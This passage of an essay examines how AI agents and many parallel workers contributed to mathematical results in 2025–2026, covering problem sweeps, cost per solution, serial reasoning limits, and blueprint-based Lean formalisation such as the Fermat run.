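This is decomposition, since the proof needs an answer for every case. But unlike the ten chemists' battery, the proof doesn't become more likely to fail as the number of cases grows, because a SAT solver always reaches an answer given enough time. The only assembly needed is a check that the cases cover all the possibilities.

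Heule and colleagues could have split the problem further. Each of the million cases contained thousands of smaller ones, which a single solver worked through in order so that it could reuse what it had learned from earlier ones.

The FunSearch researchers tried a cruder split on admissible sets. They picked ten variables at random and ran 1,024 solvers in parallel, one for each way of setting those variables, for at least 50 hours each. The solvers found only the smallest of five test sets, or three of the five when given constraints that mathematicians had designed by hand. FunSearch found four without those constraints. Running 1,024 solvers clearly didn't make up for a weaker method, though the two problems are too different to show that a better choice of variables would have helped.

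Splitting a problem into cases works only if there are finitely many cases. Heule and colleagues also conjecture that a similar limit exists for every number of groups from three up. A computer could in principle find the limit for three groups, but proving the whole conjecture would require a general argument.

### One model and a long list of problems

A language model can also attempt proofs directly, and a laboratory can give it hundreds of problems at once. People have collected more than a thousand problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, and Thomas Bloom's website tracks which are still open. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the site changed 111 problems from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, although mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier.

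In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran an agent based on Google's Gemini on all 700 problems the site listed as open in December 2025. The agent's AI checker read each proof, and human mathematicians graded the proofs that passed.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that the AI checker thought might be right | 212 |
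| Answers that people could clearly grade | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct answers to the intended question | 13 |
| Apparently new solutions | 5 |

Of the 63 correct answers, 50 relied on a reading of the problem that Erdős hadn't intended, often one that made it trivial. Checking the proofs in Lean wouldn't have ruled these out, because the proofs were valid. Another eight problems already had published solutions. One answer was in a passing remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seem not to have known that they had solved an Erdős problem. Searching the literature and working out what Erdős meant took the mathematicians longer than checking the proofs, and this work reduced the number of new solutions from nine to five.

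Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. Their experts thought none of the five new solutions would be enough for a research paper.

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes a later agent that wrote its proofs in Lean. The agent solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. If it spent $300 on each of the 353 Erdős problems, each solution cost about $12,000. A simpler agent that only alternated between writing a proof and checking it in Lean could solve the same nine problems but cost more on the hardest ones.

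In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results by an internal version of its Astra model. They included a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture and a proof that non-sofic groups exist, according to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026). OpenAI's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, said the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000 in total. Willison (2026) read this as the price of each result, and pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent money on without success.

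OpenAI called the ten results "a selection", as quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge. A commenter on Understanding AI guessed that the model had solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures OpenAI tried. If that is right, and each failure cost as much as a success, then the cost per solution rises from $200 to between $4,000 and $20,000 when failures are included.

In its next release, in October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts covering 372 problems, and it soon withdrew three of the manuscripts. It also disclosed how many problems it had given the model, about 4,000 according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026).

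According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI described 63% of the 372 problems with results as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Of the 372, 42% came with a complete proof in Lean. Each result took about three hours of computing on average, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost the same, the total is about $1,100 to $11,000 for each problem with a result.

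| Sweep | Problems attempted | Successes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős problems, Feng and colleagues | 700 | 5 apparently new solutions | 0.7% |
| Erdős problems, Tsoukalas and colleagues | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| Integer sequences, Tsoukalas and colleagues | 492 | 44 | 8.9% |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Not published | 10 | Unknown |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | About 4,000 | 372 with a result, about 234 fully solved | 9.3%, or 5.9% fully solved |

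These percentages don't measure how fast the models improved, because the lists differ in difficulty. OpenAI's October list contained far more important problems than the others. Leech and colleagues count solutions to 90 of the 500 open problems that AI models had ranked most important in mathematics.

### Many problems or one problem

One agent would need 500 days to make 4,000 three-hour attempts, while 4,000 agents could finish them in three hours. This helps a great deal if the goal is to solve as many problems as possible, no matter which ones, but someone who wants a solution to one particular problem gets nothing from the 3,999 attempts at other problems.

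The October sweep also reveals little about what more attempts at the same problems would achieve. If every problem had the same 9.3% chance of yielding a result, a second sweep of the 3,628 remaining problems would produce about 337 more results. If the model was certain to solve 372 problems and had no chance on the rest, a second sweep would produce none. One attempt per problem can't distinguish between these cases. Repeated attempts on other sets of problems suggest something in between, with some further successes and many problems that the model almost never solves.

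Failed attempts can also be useful because they help sort problems by difficulty. Bloom hoped modern techniques would clear away the obscure Erdős problems and leave a core of hard ones. Georgiev and colleagues suggest labelling some problems "AlphaEvolve-hard" so that mathematicians know to try other methods.

The problems on a list may not be fully independent either. AlphaEvolve did better when it worked on a family of related problems in one experiment, since a program that packs points well in a given dimension is often a good start for other dimensions. In OpenAI's October release, the proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions depends on two other new results in the release. Four other manuscripts cite the release's result on the zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are distributed. These proofs form short chains,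 and an agent that had never seen the earlier results would have had to prove them itself.

### Is AI mainly good at counterexamples?

In the summer of 2026, AI models disproved several old conjectures, including the Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture about networks, which had been open for about 30 years, and the Maxwell conjecture, which had been open for 153. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) collects 50 claims of AI-assisted progress on open problems, including several disproofs.

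The belief was reasonable at the time. Program search is only good at finding objects, and a short counterexample is easy to check and share, so such results would attract attention first.

Later counts don't show AI results skewing toward counterexamples. In the October release, only 78 of the 372 results, or 21%, were counterexamples. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. It also found that 32 of the top 100 problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, had been solved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025.

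The two counts probably overlap, since OpenAI's release includes many well-known problems, so they aren't independent evidence. They also measure the share of results that were counterexamples, not how good AI is at finding them. That depends on how many of the attempted conjectures were false, which nobody knows. As a rough illustration, if all the other results in the October release were proofs of true conjectures and 10% of the 4,000 conjectures were false, the model refuted about 20% of the false ones and proved 8% of the true ones. If 30% were false, it refuted 6.5% and proved 10.5%.

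The comparison with human results partly avoids this difficulty, because people faced much the same conjectures. It suggests that AI results are no more likely than human ones to be counterexamples, at least on problems that mathematicians often discuss.

### What the solved problems have in common

All these successes had a quick way to discard most bad attempts, whether a scorer, Lean or an AI checker. Problems with such a check can still be hard. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* has a collection of open problems for which a program can check any proposed solution. One is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 668 rows filled with 1 and −1 in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. A computer can check a grid almost instantly, but there are 2^446,224 possible grids. According to the comment on Understanding AI, AI systems had by then solved 3 of the 50 problems,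 mostly less interesting ones.

Successful searches also had a way to avoid trying candidates blindly. Program search uses a score to guide it, so it needs problems where partial success can be measured. Cube-and-conquer relies on early choices that rule out huge numbers of possibilities. The models that wrote proofs had no score for a half-finished proof, but they could complete a long argument within one attempt. A proof that would take a mathematician a month of sustained work can take a strong enough model a single three-hour attempt, so thousands of such proofs can proceed in parallel.

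Many of the solutions combined ideas that mathematicians already had. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve was best at finding constructions that were already within reach but that nobody had spent enough time looking for. They doubted it was the right tool for problems that need deep new insights. The new Erdős solutions in the Gemini sweep fit the same description.

Neglect explains less of the October release, because mathematicians had worked hard on many of those problems. But at least one major result still combined existing methods. In a 199-page paper, the model proved that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis. Leech and colleagues report that the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, though it also proves a new sieve result. OpenAI says this proof didn't come from its standard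 procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours of computing.

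## When does a problem need one sustained line of thought?

A strong model can do a month of a mathematician's work in a three-hour attempt, but some problems are too long or too obscure to solve in one attempt. Somebody then has to carry the work from one attempt to the next, and there are two main reasons to doubt that extra workers would speed this up much.

First, the right next question often becomes clear only after someone has answered the previous one, as happened with the theorist studying learning rates.

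Extra workers could guess the answer and start on the next question early. Suppose a project has ten stages of a week each, and each stage has three possible answers that lead to three different next stages. While one worker does the first stage, three others can do the second, one for each possible answer. Four workers then finish two stages a week. Guessing further ahead takes many more:

| Weeks to finish | Workers, with 3 possible answers per stage | Workers, with 10 possible answers per stage |
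|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 11 |
| 2 | 121 | 11,111 |
| 1 | 29,524 | 1,111,111,111 |

Going from five stages a week to ten by guessing ahead means more than squaring the number of workers. It also requires a list of the possible answers, which researchers rarely have.

The second reason is that there is no way to score a half-finished idea. A hyperparameter sweep can drop bad settings after an hour because early scores roughly predict final ones. The person working on an idea may feel that it is promising, but nobody else can test that feeling, so a laboratory can't start a thousand ideas and drop all but the best ten partway through.

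Neither argument shows how many problems need one sustained line of thought. A problem that looks sequential may also be solvable by a method that can be split into independent attempts, and a stronger model may be able to complete the whole chain of steps in one attempt.

### Long chains with no known shortcut

Computer science has a precise version of the first argument. In the circuit value problem, the input is a diagram of a circuit and the bits that enter it, and the task is to find the bit that comes out. The circuit is made of logic gates, which each take one or two bits and produce another. One computer can solve the problem quickly by working through the gates in order. But it can't evaluate a gate before the gates that feed it, and in some circuits the gates form one very long chain.

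In this theory, a problem splits well if a reasonable number of processors can solve it in very few rounds. The number of processors may grow as a fixed power of the input's size, but the number of rounds may grow only as a fixed power of the logarithm of that size. Adding a list of numbers meets this standard, since adding a million numbers in pairs takes 20 rounds instead of the 999,999 steps needed to add them one at a time.

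Nobody has found such a method for the circuit value problem. It is one of many problems called P-complete. One computer can solve each of these in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of the input's size, and each is at least as hard to split as any other problem a computer can solve that quickly. A method that split one of them would therefore split them all. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

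Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that machine learning faces the same limit. They hypothesize that for many important problems, including reasoning, decision making and predicting how physical systems change, more parallel computing isn't enough and progress requires more steps in sequence. One of their examples is Rule 110, which starts with a row of cells that are each on or off. Eight simple rules determine each row from the one before, but no known general method can find a distant row without computing all the rows in between.

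The hypothesis also distinguishes one long chain of reasoning by a language model from many short chains with the same total length. A typical model performs a fixed number of sequential steps for each word it writes, so the long chain, in which each word depends on earlier ones, contains more sequential steps. As evidence, Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Aggarwal and Welleck in which longer reasoning beat majority voting among parallel attempts on four mathematics benchmarks, with the same total number of tokens. But Brown and colleagues found that the accuracy of voting levels off long before coverage does, so using a good checker to choose among the parallel attempts might have narrowed or reversed the gap.

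These results are hard to apply to research. P-completeness concerns the hardest cases of a problem, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel method may handle most practical cases or give a good enough approximate answer. The theory also assumes that somebody can write down the whole problem at the start, including every gate. A long chain is a problem only if its steps are slow. A processor that evaluates a billion gates a second finishes a chain of a million in a millisecond, while a research project with a chain of 100 one-week steps takes almost two years.

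Lean can check a proof quickly, and in principle enough computers could find a proof by checking every possible one up to a given length at the same time. This is impossible in practice because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with length. According to Liu and colleagues, the total amount of computing matters more for such problems than the number of sequential steps. A sustained line of thought is one way to avoid most of the search, but the theory can't be used to predict when researchers need one. Records of how agents solved particular problems are more useful for that.

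### From 650 ideas to one

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic employee Jarred Sumner asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture is that all the points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of the other points.

Anthropic reports that Claude first generated and tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. In a second session, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which are agents it started and instructed. They ran 2,400 commands and thousands of numerical checks, and reviewed each other's work. Claude didn't prove the hypothesis, but it raised the 41.6% to 67.2%. Sumner, who isn't a mathematician, mostly sent encouragement such as "keep going".

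The second session went deeper than the first, but nobody knows how much the extra depth contributed to its success, because Anthropic reports no session with another 650 short attempts for comparison. The second session was also broad. *More than two thirds of the zeta zeros on the critical line* (2026), the paper on the result, lists Claude as its author and describes a search with 23 research agents running at once. The session also started with the record of the first, so Claude knew what had already failed. And it succeeded at an easier problem than the one Sumner had set, using a method that, according to the paper, can't prove the hypothesis itself.

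The transcripts are more informative than the totals. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) reproduces the work of one subagent, with notes that Claude wrote afterwards. Together with the paper, it reveals a chain of five steps:

1. A subagent called R4 looked for a structure behind the zeros and reported "NO VIABLE CANDIDATE". Along the way, it found that a quantity computed from the prime numbers was negative on 21–38% of the line.
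2. The coordinating agent saw a possible use for this and listed it among seven new directions. It started agents on four of them.
3. One of these agents, E2, worked alone for three and a half hours and found an argument that at least half of the zeros are on the line.
4. Other subagents refereed the argument, and the next morning a follow-up agent improved the half to two thirds.
5. A better choice of one function in the argument gave 67.2%.

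Each of the five steps depended on the one before, so 60 agents couldn't have done them all at once. They could explore other directions in the meantime, which was worthwhile because nobody knew which direction would work.

The successful line of thought would have been hard to identify early. R4 had failed at its own task, so a checker that kept only successes would have discarded its report. E2's instructions were to find an upper limit on the number of zeros off the line by counting the negative numbers in a certain set. Within fifty minutes, E2 had concluded that this count was zero in every range it could compute, which left nothing to measure. An hour and a half later, it wrote an argument that counted the positive numbers instead, which gave a minimum number of zeros on the line. A rule that stopped agents once their plan had failed would have stopped E2 before it wrote this argument.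 Even when E2 returned the argument, the coordinating agent's reaction was "my prior is that it's wrong".

More than one agent sustained this line of thought. E2 exchanged no messages with the 30 or so other agents in the session. It took over the earlier work by spending seven minutes reading files from three previous subagents. A human mathematician might need weeks to take over a colleague's half-finished project. The steps still have to come in order, but if agents can hand over work this quickly, a different agent can do each one, and several agents can continue from the same point in different directions.

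### Navier–Stokes in stages

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth flow could reach infinite speed in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the stages of the run, one of which involved the Euler equations for fluids with no viscosity (internal friction).

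| Stage | What it needed from earlier stages |
|---|---|
| Separate groups of agents try versions of the problem that would give a proof or a disproof | Nothing |
| Nearly 100 agents show in about 50 hours that the Euler equations can reach infinite speed with no outside force | Nothing |
| OpenAI's researchers move agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes | The Euler solution |
| Groups try different approaches to Navier–Stokes | The Euler solution |
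| The researchers use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to pool the groups' most useful insights | The groups' unfinished work |
| A group of about 10,000 agents finds the solution, 88 hours after the first agents started | The Euler solution and the pooled insights |
| GPT-6 Astra writes the proof in Lean and checks it, in another 17 hours | The finished proof |

The first two stages were independent of each other, and so were the groups within the first stage. But agents in the same group exchanged messages, so the 100 agents on the Euler problem worked as a team rather than making 100 independent attempts.

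Every later stage used an earlier result, so even if OpenAI had started more agents on the first day, none could have used the Euler solution before it was found. If the Euler group started at the same time as the first agents, the remaining stages up to the proof took about 38 hours.

Between stages, the researchers also read the Euler result, judged that Navier–Stokes had become the most promising problem, and decided when to pool the groups' findings. The groups therefore worked in something like rounds, separately for a while and then from a shared starting point. OpenAI doesn't report how well the agents would have done if they had shared everything from the beginning, or nothing at all.

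It is also unclear whether the last group needed 10,000 agents. The work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens, roughly 4,000 times as many tokens as Claude's two sessions on the zeta function. If the 10,000 agents did nearly all of it, each sent about 270 messages and wrote 13 million tokens on average. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. A hundred agents might also have succeeded once they had the Euler solution, perhaps more slowly. OpenAI also switched to a further-trained version of the model during the run, so some of the progress may have come from the better model.

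The work behind the proof began long before those 88 hours. Quanta Magazine traces the approach to Luis Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 doctoral dissertation. By 2023, he and his adviser, Diego Córdoba, had proved that a version of the Euler equations can reach infinite speed under a rough outside force. They combined infinitely many layers, each well-behaved by itself. The remaining difficulty was to do this with a smooth force. OpenAI relied heavily on their work, as did a rival project by Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, which led to a dispute over credit. The agents could read a saved copy of the internet, so they started near the end of a series of questions that had taken people years to work through.

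### Six weeks on the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, the number theorist Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude and released only as Lean code. The Lean community certified it the next day, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

Alpöge described the discovery in a four-page note, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes its main passages in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge first chose to combine two quite different ideas from a simplified "toy" setting. He then guided the work to a setting where something similar might succeed for the real problem. From there Claude increasingly took the lead, and Alpöge writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

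The note gives one example of Claude's contribution. The proof builds on Stepanov's method, which proves a version of the hypothesis for curves over finite number systems by using polynomials that equal zero many times at the same point. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that this repetition has no obvious meaning for ordinary whole numbers. The proof imitates it with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. Claude suggested using about √X lifts for a sum over the primes up to X. Nobody could have asked how long the chain should be until work in the toy setting had led to the idea of using one.

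This proof took about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November by the note's timeline, although Alpöge and Claude had been working together on various problems for months. By contrast, most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* observes that the Riemann proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding it.

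Alpöge gave most of his guidance at the beginning, when no checker could help. Lean could confirm the finished proof, but it couldn't have shown in October whether the toy setting was worth pursuing. This fits the argument that half-finished ideas need somebody's judgement, but it doesn't prove that the judgement had to come from a person, because nobody knows what Claude would have done without Alpöge. He also works for the company that makes Claude, and a four-page note is too short to include the false starts that a full transcript would.

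Even Alpöge, who guided the work, didn't have to understand all of it. Maier reports that Alpöge had not yet mastered large parts of the argument, and that a version in ordinary prose was more than 250,000 pages long.

The contrast with single-prompt results is also less sharp than it first appears, because the six weeks of guided work with one company's model built on a result that another company had just published. Alpöge's timeline starts with that mathematical result, which OpenAI announced on 6 October, the same day it released its 722 manuscripts.

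## How does a blueprint turn one long proof into many parallel jobs?

Even if finding a proof requires a sustained line of thought, many workers can help write it out in full and check it. They need a blueprint, which lays out the proof as a graph of precisely stated lemmas and shows which ones depend on which.

Lean supports this by letting people use a lemma before anyone has proved it. A user can state the lemma, write "sorry" in place of its proof, and use it in other proofs right away. Someone else can prove it later without changing those other proofs, because they depend only on the lemma's statement.

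### A small example

*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the Sensitivity Conjecture, which Hao Huang proved in 2019. A cube in n dimensions has 2^n corners. By the theorem, any set of more than half of them includes a corner with at least √n neighbors in the set. On an ordinary cube, for example, any five corners include one with at least two neighbors among the other four.

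The proof uses a matrix, a square grid of numbers with one row and one column for each corner, and its eigenvalues, which are numbers that describe how the matrix stretches space. The blueprint has four lemmas:

- **Entries.** Each entry of the matrix is 1 or −1 if the two corners are neighbors, and 0 if they are not.
- **Spectrum.** Half of the matrix's eigenvalues are √n and the other half are −√n.
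- **Interlacing.** After someone deletes k rows and the matching columns, the largest remaining eigenvalue is at least as big as the original matrix's (k + 1)th largest.
- **Degree.** In any set of corners, some corner has at least as many neighbors as the largest eigenvalue of the set's own matrix.

The theorem follows in a few lines. Picking more than half of the corners means deleting k rows, where k is less than half of the total, so the (k + 1)th largest eigenvalue of the full matrix is √n. By interlacing, the smaller matrix has an eigenvalue of at least √n, so some chosen corner has at least √n chosen neighbors.

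Four people can prove the four lemmas at the same time, while a fifth writes the final step. The person working on interlacing, a general fact about matrices, doesn't need to know that the project is about cubes. Lean checks that each proof establishes exactly the lemma in the blueprint, so the proofs fit together even if the five people never talk.

Lean can't check that a statement means what its author intended. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of proved statements matched the mathematics they were supposed to express. Such mismatches matter less in intermediate lemmas, because if an agent states a lemma oddly but the theorem still follows from it, the theorem is still true. People therefore need to read only the final theorem and the definitions it uses, however many lemmas the proof contains.

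### How many workers can a blueprint use?

Suppose a proof has 30,000 lemmas that take an hour each, and the longest chain of lemmas that depend on each other has 200. Suppose also that nobody can start on a lemma until the ones it uses have proofs. By the rule in Princeton's scheduling notes, p workers then need at most

work/p + depth = 30,000/p + 200 hours

if nobody sits idle while a lemma is ready. The reason is that in any given hour, either all the workers are busy or some are idle. All of them can be busy for at most 30,000/p hours, because after that no work remains. If some are idle, every lemma that is ready already has a worker, so the longest remaining chain gets shorter by one. That can happen at most 200 times.

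| Workers | Hours, at least | Hours, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 50 | 600 | 800 |
| 150 | 200 | 400 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 230 |
| 30,000 | 200 | 200 |

The 200-hour minimum comes from workers waiting for earlier lemmas to be proved. A complete blueprint removes this wait, because workers can assume lemmas that nobody has proved yet. If all 30,000 statements are ready and correct on the first day, 50 workers need 600 hours and 30,000 workers need one hour, however long the chain of dependent lemmas is.

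Somebody has to write the statements, and some of them will be wrong. Writing them can be quick if workers start from the theorem and split each statement into smaller ones. With ten pieces per split, five rounds produce 100,000 statements. Mistakes are harder to plan for. If a lemma turns out to be false, its replacement may depend on different lemmas, and anyone who relied on the false version may have to start again.

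### Thirty people and one paper

Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) reports that in 2014 the mathematician Terence Tao predicted that hundreds of people might one day work on the same mathematical project and that computers might check the results. Tao led a smaller project of this kind in 2023. That November, he and three colleagues posted a proof of a version of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, which says roughly that a set with unusually few different sums must have a regular structure. About thirty people then rewrote the proof in Lean so that a computer could check it. Quanta Magazine (2023) reports that they finished on 5 December, less than four weeks after the paper appeared. According to the mathematics magazine Plus, some of them were computer scientists and some just enjoyed solving puzzles.

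Tao (2023), in *Project completed! Thoughts and reflections?*, estimated that he had written only about 5% of the code. He spent most of his time organizing the blueprint and coordinating the others, many of whom proved their lemmas without understanding the whole proof. One contributor, Rémy Degenne, wrote more than 5,000 lines, all on basic facts about entropy from the paper's appendix rather than its main part.

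Tao wrote most of the blueprint himself. In a post during the project, he explained that the proof was short and elementary enough for him to do this before most of the Lean work began (Tao, 2023). He expected that a larger project would need a group to write the blueprint, and that they would still be writing it while others worked on the proofs.

### Twenty-two million questions

Tao also helped run the Equational Theories Project, which split up a large collection of questions instead of one proof. The project covered 4,694 simple algebraic laws, such as the commutative law, x·y = y·x. For each ordered pair of laws, participants sought to determine whether every operation that obeys the first also obeys the second, which makes 22,028,942 questions.

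*The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants answered all of them between September 2024 and April 2025 and checked every answer in Lean. The questions were not fully separate, because if law A implies law B and B implies C, then A implies C. Shortcuts like this left only 10,657 of the 8.2 million true implications needing a direct proof. Programs quickly refuted most of the false ones. But about two dozen, roughly one question in a million, needed their own delicate constructions, and the hardest took several months. A few hard questions probably affected the finishing date more than all the others together.

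The project also asked which implications hold for finite sets, and it settled all but one and its mirror image. *Implication semilattice of 990 quadratic quasigroup equational laws*, from March 2026, still lists that implication as undetermined. Bolan and colleagues suspect that it is false, which a single finite counterexample would prove. In the project's online discussion, Bolan and Reinke (2025) and others built finite examples of dozens of sizes that obey the first law, but by February 2026 none had violated the second.

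AI agents can now do most of the work in a project like this. In *Proving at Scale for Universal Algebra*, Araújo, Hůla and colleagues had agents study all 17,282 semigroups with up to six elements. A semigroup is a set with an associative operation. For each one, the agents proved in Lean either that some finite list of its identities implies all the others or that no such list exists. People chose the targets and restarted stalled agents, using about 1,100 prompts over three months.

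### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. It was 129 pages long and relied on a huge amount of earlier mathematics, very little of which existed in Lean. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a project to formalize a proof, with funding until 2029. The blueprint for its initial phase is 86 pages long.

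In September 2026, Anthropic announced that a team of Claude agents had formalized a complete proof in eleven days. In earlier, failed attempts, the agents made some progress but soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Those attempts still supplied about 7% of the final proof's lines, excluding boilerplate.

The agents succeeded after they moved to Prove2Me, a platform that Chen and colleagues had built at Columbia University. One of the builders, Tianyi Peng, also works at Anthropic. The platform keeps a shared graph of all the statements and records which have proofs, so an agent can pick its next job from the graph instead of remembering the whole project. Each statement also has a description in ordinary language, so agents can search for an existing result instead of proving it again.

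Prove2Me stores statements and proofs in separate files. Chen and colleagues explain that many agents editing the same files interfere with each other, and that changing one lemma forces Lean to recheck everything that depends on it. They report that in earlier projects with large swarms of agents, all changes had to pass through a single queue, which became the bottleneck.

The successful run lasted from 7 to 17 August 2026. Dozens of agents wrote statements, reviewed each other's statements and proved them. People wrote the one-line statement of the final theorem and sometimes suggested priorities, but wrote no other mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports a result of 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 smaller lemmas inside the proof files, and about 13 million lines of code.

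The agents wrote about six billion tokens, or an average of roughly 200,000 for each theorem in the final proof. That is about as much text as a long novel, while the proof files average 440 lines per theorem. If 50 agents worked without a break, each theorem took one agent about 27 minutes on average.

Before anyone worked on a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true as written, which caught several false ones early. On the ninth day, an agent found a false statement at about 10 a.m., and by 1 p.m. the agents had corrected it and proved the whole branch that contained it. Reviewers also made mistakes. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma after arguing that one case was fine, but another agent worked the case out and found a counterexample before anyone had tried to write a proof.

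The graph showed the agents which statements were still open but not how hard they were to prove, and the agents' time estimates were sometimes far off. The proof relies on several deep results, including a theorem about elliptic curves by Barry Mazur. On the morning of the fifth day, the agents' shared plan estimated that the rest of Mazur's argument would take one to three weeks. They finished it at 9:40 that evening. On the tenth day, a step estimated at "weeks" took a little over two hours, mostly because an earlier proof already contained the hard part. The agents also underestimated some work. On the fourth day, an agent discovered that a lemma labelled as a few days' work depended on a theorem that the plan estimated would take months.

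At ten in the evening on the eleventh day, an agent proved the last open statement. Within seconds, the platform marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved, along with two of the deepest results it depends on. The agents had already written those proofs assuming the unproved statements were true, so the proofs needed no further work.

This way of working creates a risk of circular reasoning. Prove2Me checks each proof separately and assumes the lemmas it uses are true, so two lemmas could depend on each other without any check failing. Anthropic therefore rebuilt all 29,511 theorems as one Lean project, a build that would have failed if any part of the proof were missing. A separately written version of Lean's core checker also accepted the result.

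Working in isolation also led to repetition. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files match statements in other files word for word, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files.

It is hard to tell how much of the success came from the shared graph, because Anthropic doesn't report how long the failed attempts lasted or whether they used the same model. Chen and colleagues' comparison of Prove2Me with another team's earlier project has a similar problem. The earlier project used 30,000 agent runs and about $100,000 of computing to formalize a combinatorics textbook in a week. On Prove2Me, six agents formalized a different textbook in 13 days, producing slightly more lines of code, but they used newer models and the books may differ in difficulty. Still, if the earlier project had been able to use its agents efficiently, it should have finished far more than twice as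 fast as the six agents.

### Who writes the blueprint?

Tao based the Freiman–Ruzsa blueprint largely on a paper he co-wrote. On Prove2Me, a person usually proposes a project and approves its main statements, called milestones, and agents add the lemmas in between. Chen and colleagues found milestones necessary because agents without shared targets may state the same lemma in incompatible ways and then be unable to use each other's proofs.

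In the Fermat run, agents wrote all the statements except the final theorem. They followed Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor's published account of Wiles's argument, and took the opening step from the Imperial College blueprint. Their main task was to break known arguments into pieces small enough to prove in Lean.

Some AI provers split single problems into subgoals. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (2025) uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, to get better at proving theorems this way. Chen and colleagues report that the DeepSeek-Prover series has reached 88.9% on miniF2F, a set of competition-style problems. That score doesn't measure how much the subgoals contributed, and a competition problem needs far fewer of them than Fermat's Last Theorem.

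A proposed subgoal can also be false, and a second agent can help by disproving it. In the Prove2Me project on the Sensitivity Conjecture, one agent based a proof on a lemma that another agent then disproved. The first agent added a missing condition, and the corrected lemma completed that branch of the proof. In 2026, agents could therefore propose and repair subgoals, both for a small theorem and in a project with almost 30,000 statements. In both cases, however, mathematicians had already published a proof.

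### What if nobody knows the proof?

Anthropic says the new part of the Fermat run was the verification. The agents knew that a proof existed and what its main steps were, so they could safely work on thousands of pieces at once. A blueprint for an open problem is a guess, and if it has ten key lemmas that each independently have a 90% chance of being true, the whole plan has only about a 35% chance of working.

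That makes it risky to fill in everything at the same time. Suppose each plan for a proof takes 1,000 jobs and depends on its own doubtful lemma, which has a 20% chance of being true. It takes five plans on average to find one that works, so doing every job in each plan would take 5,000 jobs. If one job is enough to test the lemma, testing it first would reduce the total to about 1,004, but the other 999 jobs in each plan would have to wait for the result. As with Nelson's aircraft, whether to wait depends on how much the time is worth.

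Wiles's own proof shows what can happen when a plan is wrong. He announced it in June 1993, and two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap. Wiles spent a year trying to repair it, first alone and then with Taylor, until he realized that an approach he had discarded earlier would work. With a blueprint, a thousand helpers could have finished every other part of the proof in the meantime. They could also have worked on the faulty step, but the solution was to replace it with one that wouldn't have been in the blueprint.

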